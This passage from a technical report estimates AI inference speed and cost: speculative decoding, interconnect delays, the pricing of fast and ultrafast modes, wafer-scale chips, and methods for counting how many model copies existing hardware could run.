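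A batch of 300 would add three times as much, so an operator who wants fast copies has to run fewer than 300. The chips then read all the weights for fewer copies, which raises the cost of each copy. The delay of the exchanges sets the top speed, because an operator can always shrink the batch until the amount of data no longer matters. Limited network bandwidth makes it expensive to get close to that speed.

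Erdil's full model includes this effect, along with KV caches and more realistic delays. One of its efficient setups for Llama 3 70B uses eight H100s to run 127 copies at 69 tokens a second each. That is less than a third of the top speed in the table, but it already takes four to five times the chip time that the arithmetic alone would need.

Measurements suggest that network bandwidth is only part of the explanation. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-397B, a large sparse model, on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. When they raised the batch from one copy to 256, each copy's time per token grew more than 3.5-fold. They attribute this to the KV caches and, in the sparse model, to bigger batches using more experts. If the slowdown is 3.5-fold, the 256 copies together write about 73 times as many tokens per second as a single copy does on the same chips.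 The single copy therefore runs 3.5 times as fast but uses about 73 times as much chip time per token.

Running only one copy is an extreme case, because a few copies could share the chips at nearly the same speed. Even so, the factor is far from three.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding makes copies faster without adding chips. A model has to write its tokens one after another, but it can check several guessed tokens in one step, just as it can read a whole prompt at once. The chips read the weights once for all the guesses and wait only once to exchange data with each other.

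1. A small, fast model writes a few tokens, say four, and records the probability q that it gave to each.
2. The large model processes all four in a single step, which gives its own probability p for each of them.
3. Starting from the first guess, the program accepts each token with probability p ÷ q, or with certainty if p is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection it throws away that token and all the later ones. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave more probability than the small one did, in proportion to the difference.
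5. The small model starts guessing again from there.

The acceptance rule corrects exactly for the small model's errors, so the output has the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone. Bad guesses slow generation but don't make the output worse.

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, gives the standard formula, which assumes that each guess has the same chance α of being accepted. With γ guesses per step,

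**average tokens per step = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

The 1 is there because the large model always supplies one token itself, either the replacement for a rejected guess or an extra token when all the guesses were right. (Erdil's formula leaves out the extra token and so gives slightly lower gains.) If the small model takes a fraction c of the large model's time per token, then

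**speed-up = average tokens per step ÷ (1 + γc).**

If the acceptance rate is 80% and the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, a step with four guesses yields 3.36 tokens on average and takes 1.4 times as long as a normal step. The copy then runs 2.4 times as fast. With eight guesses, a step yields 4.33 tokens but takes 1.8 times as long, so the copy runs no faster than with four, because the later guesses are accepted less often.

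In tests with models of the Llama series, Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90%. At 80%, with guesses from Llama 3 8B, the speed of Llama 3.1 405B in the full model doubles from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and the cost per token rises by 12%. The gain for Llama 3 70B is less clear. The paper's text reports 66%, but the speeds it lists, 69 and 95 tokens a second, differ by only 38%.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that current methods of guessing ahead triple the rate at which Kimi K2.6 writes at a given batch size, but raise total throughput only 1.6 to 2 times because they don't speed up reading the input. Guessing ahead also relies on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and an operator can use those to run more copies instead. Larger batches leave fewer units idle, so they gain less from guessing ahead.

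Sah measured the effect on one A10G, a small Nvidia data-centre chip, running Google's Gemma 4 E4B. A small helper model, made to predict Gemma's next tokens (multi-token prediction), guessed two tokens at a time. Across 360 requests for poems, reasoning problems and tool calls, this made Gemma 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast, raising its speed from about 97 tokens a second to around 200. Each step yielded 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, but the speedup was smaller because guessing and checking made each step roughly a fifth longer.

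These measurements also show that the formula's assumption of equal, independent chances is wrong, and that more guesses survive than it predicts. On the poems, the first guess survived 74% of the time. The first two both survived 63% of the time, compared with the 55% expected if the second had the same, independent chance. Text seems to have easy stretches in which one right guess makes the next more likely. Sah's study has not been peer-reviewed. Its chip served one request at a time, so a busy rack would gain less.

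### How well the model fits

The square-root rule agrees well with older measurements. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. It also works for Llama. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second. From this, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion one. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the speeds leading providers offered.

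Memory bandwidth has a weak effect on speed in practice too. Groq's chips, which keep the weights in very fast memory on the chip, have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but the service was only two to three times as fast as the best on Nvidia hardware. If speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, Groq's service should be about 2.9 times as fast.

Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the simple version leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out. The full model includes them and gives much lower speeds. With eight-bit weights, its top speed for Llama 3 70B on H100s is 152 tokens a second, about half of what the simple formula gives. At least one provider in 2024 was faster for its price than the full model allowed, so the model fits that case only if the provider was using speculative decoding or something similar.

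In recent tests by Taneja and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 chip and 1.43 on eight. The copy ran 1.9 times as fast on eight times the hardware, so each token used 4.2 times the chip time. Exchanging data between chips took up 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds. The remaining 1.0 millisecond was still about three times what it would have been if the eight chips had divided the work perfectly. The rest of the loss happened inside the chips, which use their memory less efficiently when each has only a small piece of work and need time to start each operation.

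The benchmarks for Kimi K2.5 support the same conclusion. Before the corrections described in the rack example, Epoch AI's theory overestimated measured performance fivefold on average. The extra 5 milliseconds per step alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second, or perhaps 600 with speculative decoding, no matter how many chips it has.

### What faster links change

Erdil's top speed exists because exchanges between chips take longer as more chips are added. Adding chips slows exchanges much less in newer systems, where a switch lets each chip in a server or rack send data to all the others at once. Results no longer have to travel round a ring, and some switches can add up the results themselves.

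Taneja and colleagues used such switches to speed up exchanges between H200s. Standard software makes the chips confirm that they are all ready before each exchange. In the new method, the chips start fetching data immediately, then check whether it is complete and try again if it isn't. Going from two chips to eight lengthened an exchange only from 2.36 to 2.44 microseconds, compared with an increase from 3.36 to 5.11 microseconds with the best standard method.

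In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) tested new software on a GB200 rack. It cut the time for a small exchange between four chips from 11.0 microseconds to 2.37. They estimate that the physical minimum is 1.4 microseconds, regardless of the number of chips. With 64 chips, the exchange still took only about 2.4 microseconds, about 70% above that minimum. Erdil's formula gives 14 microseconds for a 64-chip replica.

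If we replace the growing delay in that formula with a fixed 2.4 microseconds, and the H100s with GB200s, 64 chips could run Llama 3 70B at about 960 tokens a second per copy, four times the H100 limit. With full batches, this would take just under four times the minimum chip time, again ignoring network bandwidth. There would also no longer be an optimum number of chips, because adding more would always help a little until the rack is full. Beyond that, the slower links between racks would bring back the growing delay.

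*Efficient LLM Inference*, by Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA Research (2025), uses a similar formula with a fixed delay of 1.5 microseconds per exchange for large groups of chips. These are the theoretical top speeds it reports, in tokens per second, for a single copy with 4,000 tokens of context on chips that read 4 terabytes a second.

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
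| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights, sparse) | 52 | 196 | 661 |

By this estimate, running a dense model with 405 billion weights at AI 2027's 400 tokens a second would take about 50 chips. According to the same study, the 128 chips that run one copy of this model at 776 tokens a second could instead run about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens a second. The study's formulas also imply that 50 copies could share those chips at more than 700 tokens a second each, though together they would produce only about a tenth as many tokens as the 12,000.

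Systems in use are much slower than these limits, and the links are no longer the main reason. In tests with eight copies and contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, the faster exchanges of Shen and colleagues shortened the time per token by only 7 to 13%. The 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI had to add per step come to about 80 microseconds for each of Kimi's 61 layers. A few exchanges of 2.4 microseconds would take far less. Much of that added time is probably software overhead. Taneja and colleagues ran all the operations for a token as one continuous program, which made Qwen3.5-397B 2.2 times as fast as with the widely used vLLM software, even before they improved the exchanges. Developers can therefore expect better software to make copies faster on the chips they already own.

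Better chips would not be enough to reach much higher speeds. Davies and colleagues calculate that faster memory could let a copy of the 405-billion-parameter model produce between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second with a context of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that developers would need smaller models, shorter contexts, or new methods that let a model write more of its tokens in parallel to reach 10,000 tokens a second.

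## What does one fast or long-thinking copy cost today?

At list prices in 2026, a copy of a leading model that writes without a break costs about $5 an hour, or about $24 in a fast mode. These figures cover only the text it writes. Agents also read long transcripts, which can cost ten times as much as the writing. A copy that works on one hard problem for days can cost hundreds of dollars.

### The price of a faster copy

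Anthropic sells some of its Claude models at two speeds. Fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this mode runs the same model in a different configuration, so the answers are just as good.

Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, at six times the standard price. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that this raised the price of output from $25 to $150 per million tokens, with a half-price offer until 16 February. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.7 had the same fast price. Anthropic cut it to $50 with Opus 4.8, twice the standard price, and later models have kept that ratio. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists standard output at $20 for Opus 5.5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $40 for the company's most capable generally available model.

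| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price ratio | Hourly cost of a fast copy, compared with a standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 15 times |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | 5 times |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | 5 times |
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | 5 times |

The last column is larger than the price ratio because a fast copy also writes more tokens in an hour. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed. That is 190,000 tokens an hour, which cost $4.75. At 2.5 times the speed, it writes 475,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $24 at $50 per million.

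If prices followed hardware use, the last column would also show how many standard copies a developer has to give up to run one fast copy. One fast copy would displace 5 standard copies, or 15 at the original premium. In general,

**standard copies displaced = speed ratio × ratio of hardware used per token.**

The speed ratio is known, at least as an upper limit. The hardware ratio isn't, because Anthropic publishes only the price.

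### Why the price need not follow hardware use

The price of fast mode fell to a third within a few months, while the advertised speedup stayed at 2.5 times. Better software may explain part of the cut, but the hardware needed for a fast token is unlikely to have fallen by exactly two thirds between one version of Opus and the next. The half-price offer in the first days can't have been due to hardware.

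The same prices could reflect a wide range of hardware costs, depending on profit margins. Suppose that half of the standard price of $25 is margin, which is Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's models. A million standard tokens then cost $12.50 to produce. If Anthropic sold the fast version at cost, a million fast tokens would cost $50 to produce, four times as much, and a fast copy would displace 10 standard ones. If three quarters of the fast price were margin, a fast token would cost the same to produce as a standard one, and a fast copy would displace only 2.5. SemiAnalysis thinks that fast modes may well have higher margins, because customers have shown that they will pay for speed.

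Benchmarks suggest that fast and slow copies differ more in the hardware they use than in price. On GB200 racks serving Kimi models, raising the speed from 64 to 141 tokens a second cut the number of copies per chip from 140 to about 5, so one fast copy displaced 27 slower ones. In another benchmark, SemiAnalysis found that raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so one fast copy displaced about 300 slower ones.

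How can Anthropic sell 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, if hardware costs rise this steeply? One possible answer is that fast mode also doubles the price of input, which is most of an agent's bill. At Opus 5's standard prices of $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the median call in the AgentX benchmark costs:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 136,000 | 6.8 cents |
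| New input | 5,700 | 2.8 cents |
| Output | 444 | 1.1 cents |
| Total | 142,000 | 10.8 cents |

A copy that made such calls without waiting would cost about $46 an hour instead of $4.75. In fast mode, each call costs another 10.8 cents. If reading the input uses the same hardware in both modes, the whole surcharge can pay for faster writing. Anthropic could then spend nearly 11 times as much on each output token without earning less per call, which is close to the twelvefold rise in cost that SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi. For a short chat with 6,000 tokens of new input and 800 of output, the surcharge would cover only 3.5 times the hardware.

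Anthropic also limits how much fast mode it sells. Fast mode has its own rate limits, and requests return an error when demand exceeds those limits or the available capacity. A company that rations a product this way can charge less than the price at which supply would meet demand.

The developers don't publish how their fast modes work. Goedecke, a commentator on AI engineering, is fairly confident that Anthropic's mode runs smaller batches on ordinary chips. The billing fits the idea that fast copies run separately. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, a user who switches to fast mode mid-conversation pays the full uncached price for the whole context. For Opus 5 with 142,000 tokens of context, that would be $1.42 before any output. In the same guide, Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

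Anthropic charges half the standard price for batch processing, in which requests have no fixed place in the queue and the answers come later. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 therefore cost $10, $20 or $40, depending on how soon the customer wants them. These prices don't matter to a developer that runs its own copies. To run a fast copy, the developer gives up other work that the same chips could have done. The benchmarks are a better guide to the amount of lost work than the price list, though they cover other models.

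### Chips that keep the weights close

OpenAI sells faster service as Fast mode, which was called Priority processing until 30 July 2026, and as Ultrafast, which is much quicker and runs on different chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that summer, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. That top speed is 89 times human thinking speed by Epoch AI's convention and 56 times by AI 2027's. Ultrafast is therefore already faster than the fictional copies in AI 2027, though OpenAI offers it only to select customers and says it will expand access as capacity grows.

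The chips come from Cerebras, which makes each one from an entire silicon wafer. Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips. A GPU keeps the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor, but Cerebras puts the memory on the processor itself, spread among 900,000 small cores, so that the weights are next to the circuits that use them. This memory, called SRAM, is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so little of it fits on the chip.

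Cerebras (2026) reports that its newest wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes a second. The wafer has 75 times the bandwidth of a GB200 rack but only about a three-hundredth of the memory. It can read its whole memory in one microsecond, while a GB200 chip needs 23 milliseconds to read its own.

Because each wafer holds so little, a large model has to be spread over many. Kimi K2.6, with 500 gigabytes of weights, would fill 12 wafers, or four of the company's three-wafer CS-4 systems. As Er (2026) describes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and tokens pass from one wafer to the next. While one copy's token is on the third wafer, the other wafers can work on tokens from other copies. A chain of 12 wafers can therefore serve a dozen or more copies without slowing any of them down.

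The 12 wafers must also hold the KV caches. After storing Kimi's weights, they would have 28 gigabytes left, enough for six copies with 128,000 tokens in context each. A GB200 rack can hold 2,900 such copies. To match it, an operator would need about 300 wafers, or 100 CS-4 systems. Using on-chip memory to gain speed therefore reduces the number of copies more for agents than for short chats.

Groq, whose designs Nvidia now sells, also keeps weights in on-chip memory, but its chips are of ordinary size. Each holds much less than a wafer, so the same model needs many more chips. A compiler works out in advance when each chip will send and receive data, which saves the time that GPUs spend coordinating.

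These are the speeds reported for such systems in the second half of 2026, plus two results for Nvidia GPUs. The Gemma and Llama figures come from *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026).

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one copy | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 520 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq | up to 3,431 | 410 |
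| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras CS-4 | 2,100 to 2,500 | 250 to 300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | 89 |
| GLM-5 (744 billion weights) | Eight Nvidia B200s with TileRT software | 340 to 494 | 40 to 59 |
| GLM-5 | Nvidia GPUs with conventional software | 181 to 256 | 21 to 30 |

Only the GLM-5 results come from an independent benchmark. The highest speeds also belong to small models. Gemma has 31 billion weights and can't do the work of a leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, runs at about a sixth of the speed of GPT-OSS-120B.

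Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPUs. At 4,400 tokens a second for the CS-4, that implies a GPU speed of about 147, so the comparison must be with a fairly slow GPU service. SemiAnalysis got two to three times that GPU speed from eight GPUs running a model six times as large. It used TileRT, software that runs the whole model as one continuous program, much as Taneja and colleagues did.

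TileRT gives all eight chips to a single copy. At the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid for an H100, eight chips would cost $56 an hour, or $46 per million tokens at 340 tokens a second. This estimate is rough, because B200s are newer and normally cost more to rent, while large buyers pay less than Patil did. But it is in the same range as the $40 to $80 that Anthropic charges for fast output.

The Chinese developers Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast tiers that run on TileRT, called MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed and GLM-5.1 HighSpeed respectively. SemiAnalysis argues that GPUs, though slower than Cerebras's wafers, have an advantage because an operator can use the same GPUs for a few fast copies in the morning and thousands of slow ones in the afternoon. With specialised chips, the operator has to choose its fast capacity when it orders the hardware, and changing it takes months. However, engineers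 have to adapt TileRT to each new model, and by August 2026 its public version supported only a few.

### What ultrafast copies cost

OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast gives no price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the standard version at $20 per million output tokens. At 54 tokens a second, a standard copy costs about $4 an hour. An Ultrafast copy at the same price per token would cost $54 an hour, but OpenAI will presumably charge more.

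Even a very fast copy can be cheap to run if the model is small. In August 2025, Cerebras sold GPT-OSS-120B at over 3,000 tokens a second for $0.69 per million output tokens (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One copy writing continuously would have cost about $7.50 an hour. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's top model, wrote 56 tokens a second at $75 per million, or about $15 an hour. The GPT-OSS-120B copy wrote more than 50 times as much text for half the money, though it was a less capable model.

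The specialised chips are also becoming cheaper to run. Wafers are good at writing, but they have no special advantage in reading prompts, which depends on arithmetic. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which AMD GPUs read the prompts and pass the KV caches to the wafers. On a public service running GPT-OSS-120B, the system produced five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. This suggests that reading prompts had taken up at least four fifths of the wafers' capacity. The measurement comes from the vendor and covers about four hours on one day.

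A copy that writes 14 times as fast finishes its work less than 14 times as fast, because some of the time goes on other steps, such as running tools. In Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from various professions, Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times as fast as standard Sol. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, then about 12% of the original time went on steps that the wafers didn't speed up. Even with infinitely fast writing, Ultrafast would have finished only about nine times as fast as standard Sol. The same limit applies to Anthropic's fast mode, which speeds up the writing but does little to shorten the wait for the first token.

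### What a long thought costs

A copy costs more per hour if it runs faster, and it needs more hours if it thinks for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that most people find easy. In the cheaper setting, o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%, at about $3,400 per puzzle if the price per token was the same. The Foundation later suggested that the true cost might be nearer $30,000 per puzzle, because it had come to think that o1-pro, a much more expensive model, was a better comparison.

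Most of that money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. The model made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one, using about 55,000 tokens per attempt in both. In this report's terms, OpenAI ran about 170 times as many copies in the expensive setting and picked an answer from their results.

By 2026, single copies could work usefully for days. In September, Epoch AI ran models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems that originated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, so there must have been more than 700 of them if each stayed within the limit.

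At Opus 5's standard price, $300 buys 12 million output tokens, which one copy would write in 63 hours, just under the time limit. By Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per working day, a person would need 50 working days to think that much. In fast mode, $300 buys half as many tokens, and the copy would write them in less than 13 hours. An agent with AgentX's mix of reading and writing would spend the $300 in six and a half hours at standard speed.

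The cost of an agent's task also grows faster than the task's length, because the developer charges for the whole cached transcript again at every call. If each call adds 800 tokens to the transcript, 444 of them written by the model, the context reaches 128,000 tokens after 160 calls. By then, Opus 5's output has cost $1.80 and the cached input about $5. After 320 calls, the output has cost $3.60 and the cached input $20, because the model has read four times as many cached tokens.

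Agents limit this by condensing their history from time to time, at the risk of losing something they need later. Price cuts also help. Cached tokens for Opus 5.5 cost $0.20 per million instead of $0.50, a much larger reduction than for its output tokens.

### Cheaper for the same result, but not at the frontier

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with historical prices and found that the cost of reaching a given level of ability, measured by benchmark score, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $300 now would cost $30 to $60 in a year.

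Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, which lowers profit margins. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with public weights, where competition keeps prices close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They found that better models and software accounted for an improvement of about threefold a year. This is the figure that matters for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, since lower margins don't make a chip produce more tokens.

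Recent price lists show the same trend. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. OpenAI then cut Terra's price in July 2026 to $12 per million output tokens, against $30 for GPT-5.5. Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same work. A customer quoted by Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5 at high effort with 20 to 25% fewer output tokens. Combined with Opus 5.5's lower price per token, this would make the output for a task 36 to 40% cheaper, though a testimonial chosen by the seller is weak evidence.

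Prices for the best available models have gone up as well as down. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 in 2025, $25 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, $50 for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's top price rose from $30 for GPT-5.5 to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost of a task depends at least as much on how long the model thinks as on the price per token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench, a set of programming tasks, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task. Fable 5, on its highest setting, scored 70.5% at $17.32, more than twice as much.

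Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, however. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Opus 5 scored 30.2% in a run that cost $20,700. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a run that cost $25,100.

The largest bills now come from running many copies for a long time. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. At Fable 5.2's list price, the output would have cost about $230,000 if each agent had written continuously at Opus 5's speed. Time spent waiting for tools would lower that figure, and charges for reading the transcripts would raise it, probably by more. Anthropic, which owns or rents the chips, paid less than a customer would have, but it couldn't use those chips for anything else during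 the 30 hours.

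## How many copies could existing hardware run?

The Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run between 14 million and 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each copy has in its context. Other forecasters instead start from the hardware that trained a model, the computing power of the human brain, or the number of tokens a company already produces. Their results range from a single copy to hundreds of millions, mostly because they count different amounts of hardware and disagree about how much computing a copy needs.

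### Reusing the chips that trained the model

When a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the finished model. Training takes so much more computing than running one copy that the chips can run a great many copies at once.

A rule of thumb shows how many. To train on one token, the chips do about six operations per weight, two to predict the token and four to work out how the weights should change. Writing a token takes only two. In the time that training took, the same chips could therefore write three times as many tokens as the model trained on, provided they worked just as efficiently. This gives

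**number of copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of training in seconds × thinking speed of one copy).**

The size of a model doesn't affect how many copies its training chips could run, because extra weights increase the compute needed for training and for running by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives 10 trillion as a typical number of training tokens for models at the level of GPT-4. If training lasts 100 days, the same chips could then generate 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for 350,000 copies at 10 tokens a second or 100,000 at 35. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for GPT-4 in 2023 and got 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second.

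The number of possible copies rises with each generation because developers train larger models on more text. Davidson expected each generation to use ten times as much text, which would allow 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the number at "millions", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested that developers might run the equivalent of 100 million people.

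Holden Karnofsky gave one of the highest estimates in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined a human-level AI arriving around 2036 and took its computing needs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated them partly from the brain. Training would take 10³⁰ operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second:

**10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.**

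The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, so there might soon be billions of them.

None of this hardware exists. A training run of 10³⁰ operations would be about 50,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The number of copies also depends on how much computing power each is assumed to need. Karnofsky used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same hardware would run 30 million copies.

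*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it. An overhang here means that the hardware to run many powerful AIs already exists when somebody develops the first one. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 H100s, and devrandom estimates that one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with such a model, so the cluster could generate about 48 million. A commenter noticed that the post mixes up two speeds for each copy, so the answer is either 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens a second or 1.2 million at 40.

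These numbers are several times higher than the formula gives for a typical training run. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and chips that can generate 48 million tokens a second could finish that training in about 11 days. Meta's cluster was much larger than a 70-billion-weight model needed, and the company was also training a model with 400 billion weights. If Meta had trained the 70-billion-weight model on a smaller cluster over 100 days, that cluster could have run only about 170,000 copies at 30 tokens a second. All 24,000 chips could run roughly 280,000 copies of the larger model.

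The main weakness of this method is its assumption that chips generate text as efficiently as they train models. They do so only with large batches and short contexts, because memory bandwidth limits generation but hardly limits training. For agents with 100,000 tokens in context, the formula greatly overestimates how many copies could run.

The formula can also underestimate the number of copies, because a developer may have much more hardware than it used for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models were generating about 220 million tokens a second in late 2025, more than 60 times what the formula gives for the hardware used to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

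### Comparing chips with the brain

Some forecasters ignore tokens and ask how many human brains' worth of computing the chips can do:

**number of copies = operations per second available ÷ operations per second of one brain.**

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025 and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips running models reach only part of their maximum arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI assumes between 5% and 30%. That leaves about 10²⁵ useful operations a day, or a little over 10²⁰ a second. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second and each AI copy needs the same, OpenAI could run roughly 100,000 copies.

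The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that this much computing could do what the brain does, given the right software. Other researchers assume far more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. All the chips OpenAI used for running models could support one copy at the low end of that range and a tenth of a copy at the high end.

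Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for drug development, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, give an 80% chance that an AI's computing needs lie within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. At the low end, 10¹⁶, OpenAI could run about 12,000 copies. They also estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. Combining these estimates, they put the chance that an AI will do a person's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%, assuming that developers have solved the software problems.

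This method relies on the number of operations the brain does, but nobody knows that number or whether it matters for a language model. Comparing the brain with an existing model partly tests the method. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 does 100 to 600 billion operations per token. If one of METR's hour-long software tasks takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5 does between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations to complete it. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in that hour, 6 to 360 times as many. A brain doing 10²⁰ a second would do at least 600,000 times as many as GPT-5.

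OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI's guess would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands for the model to need close to 10²⁰ operations a second. At least for software tasks of this kind, the higher brain estimate is useless as a guide to the number of copies. It is harder to rule out for other human work, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including those that take people years to learn, and we can't tell from any existing model how much computing that takes.

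### Counting the tokens a company produces

Epoch AI's preferred method starts from the tokens that OpenAI's models write:

**number of workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's working day.**

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's daily token count in two ways. The first is to divide OpenAI's 10²⁵ daily operations by the operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second is to multiply the number of ChatGPT messages, probably about 4 billion a day by September 2025, by an average length that Epoch AI takes to be 4,000 tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software gives 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

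The number of tokens an AI needs to do a day's work is less certain. If one AI token were worth one token of human thought, it would need 240,000, Epoch AI's figure, but the METR tasks suggest that GPT-5 needs more.

| Basis for the conversion | Tokens for one working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, if GPT-5 uses few tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
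| METR tasks, if GPT-5 uses many tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining the conversions, Epoch AI arrives at a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. (Epoch AI also says that the brain method gives a number about 500 times smaller, but 100,000 is only 70 times smaller than 7 million.)

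A digital worker here means an amount of work, not a running copy. People work eight hours a day and copies can run for 24, so a copy that thinks at human speed does the work of three people. The 80 million workers in the first row would equal about 26 million such copies. If each copy ran at 35 tokens a second, just over 6 million copies would produce the same 19 trillion tokens.

Unlike the brain method, this one uses evidence about how much work a model does with its tokens. But the evidence comes from software tasks that GPT-5 can do, and the number of tokens needed for a given amount of work differs between kinds of work. The token count is also rough, because it depends directly on the average message length. If that were 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the usage estimate would fall from 20 trillion tokens to 5 trillion. Epoch AI checks its total against Google's, which was over 30 trillion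 a day in July 2025, but Google very likely counts the tokens its models read as well as those they write.

### Calculating what the chips could produce

The most direct method multiplies the number of racks by the throughput of each:

**number of copies = racks × tokens per second per rack ÷ thinking speed of one copy.**

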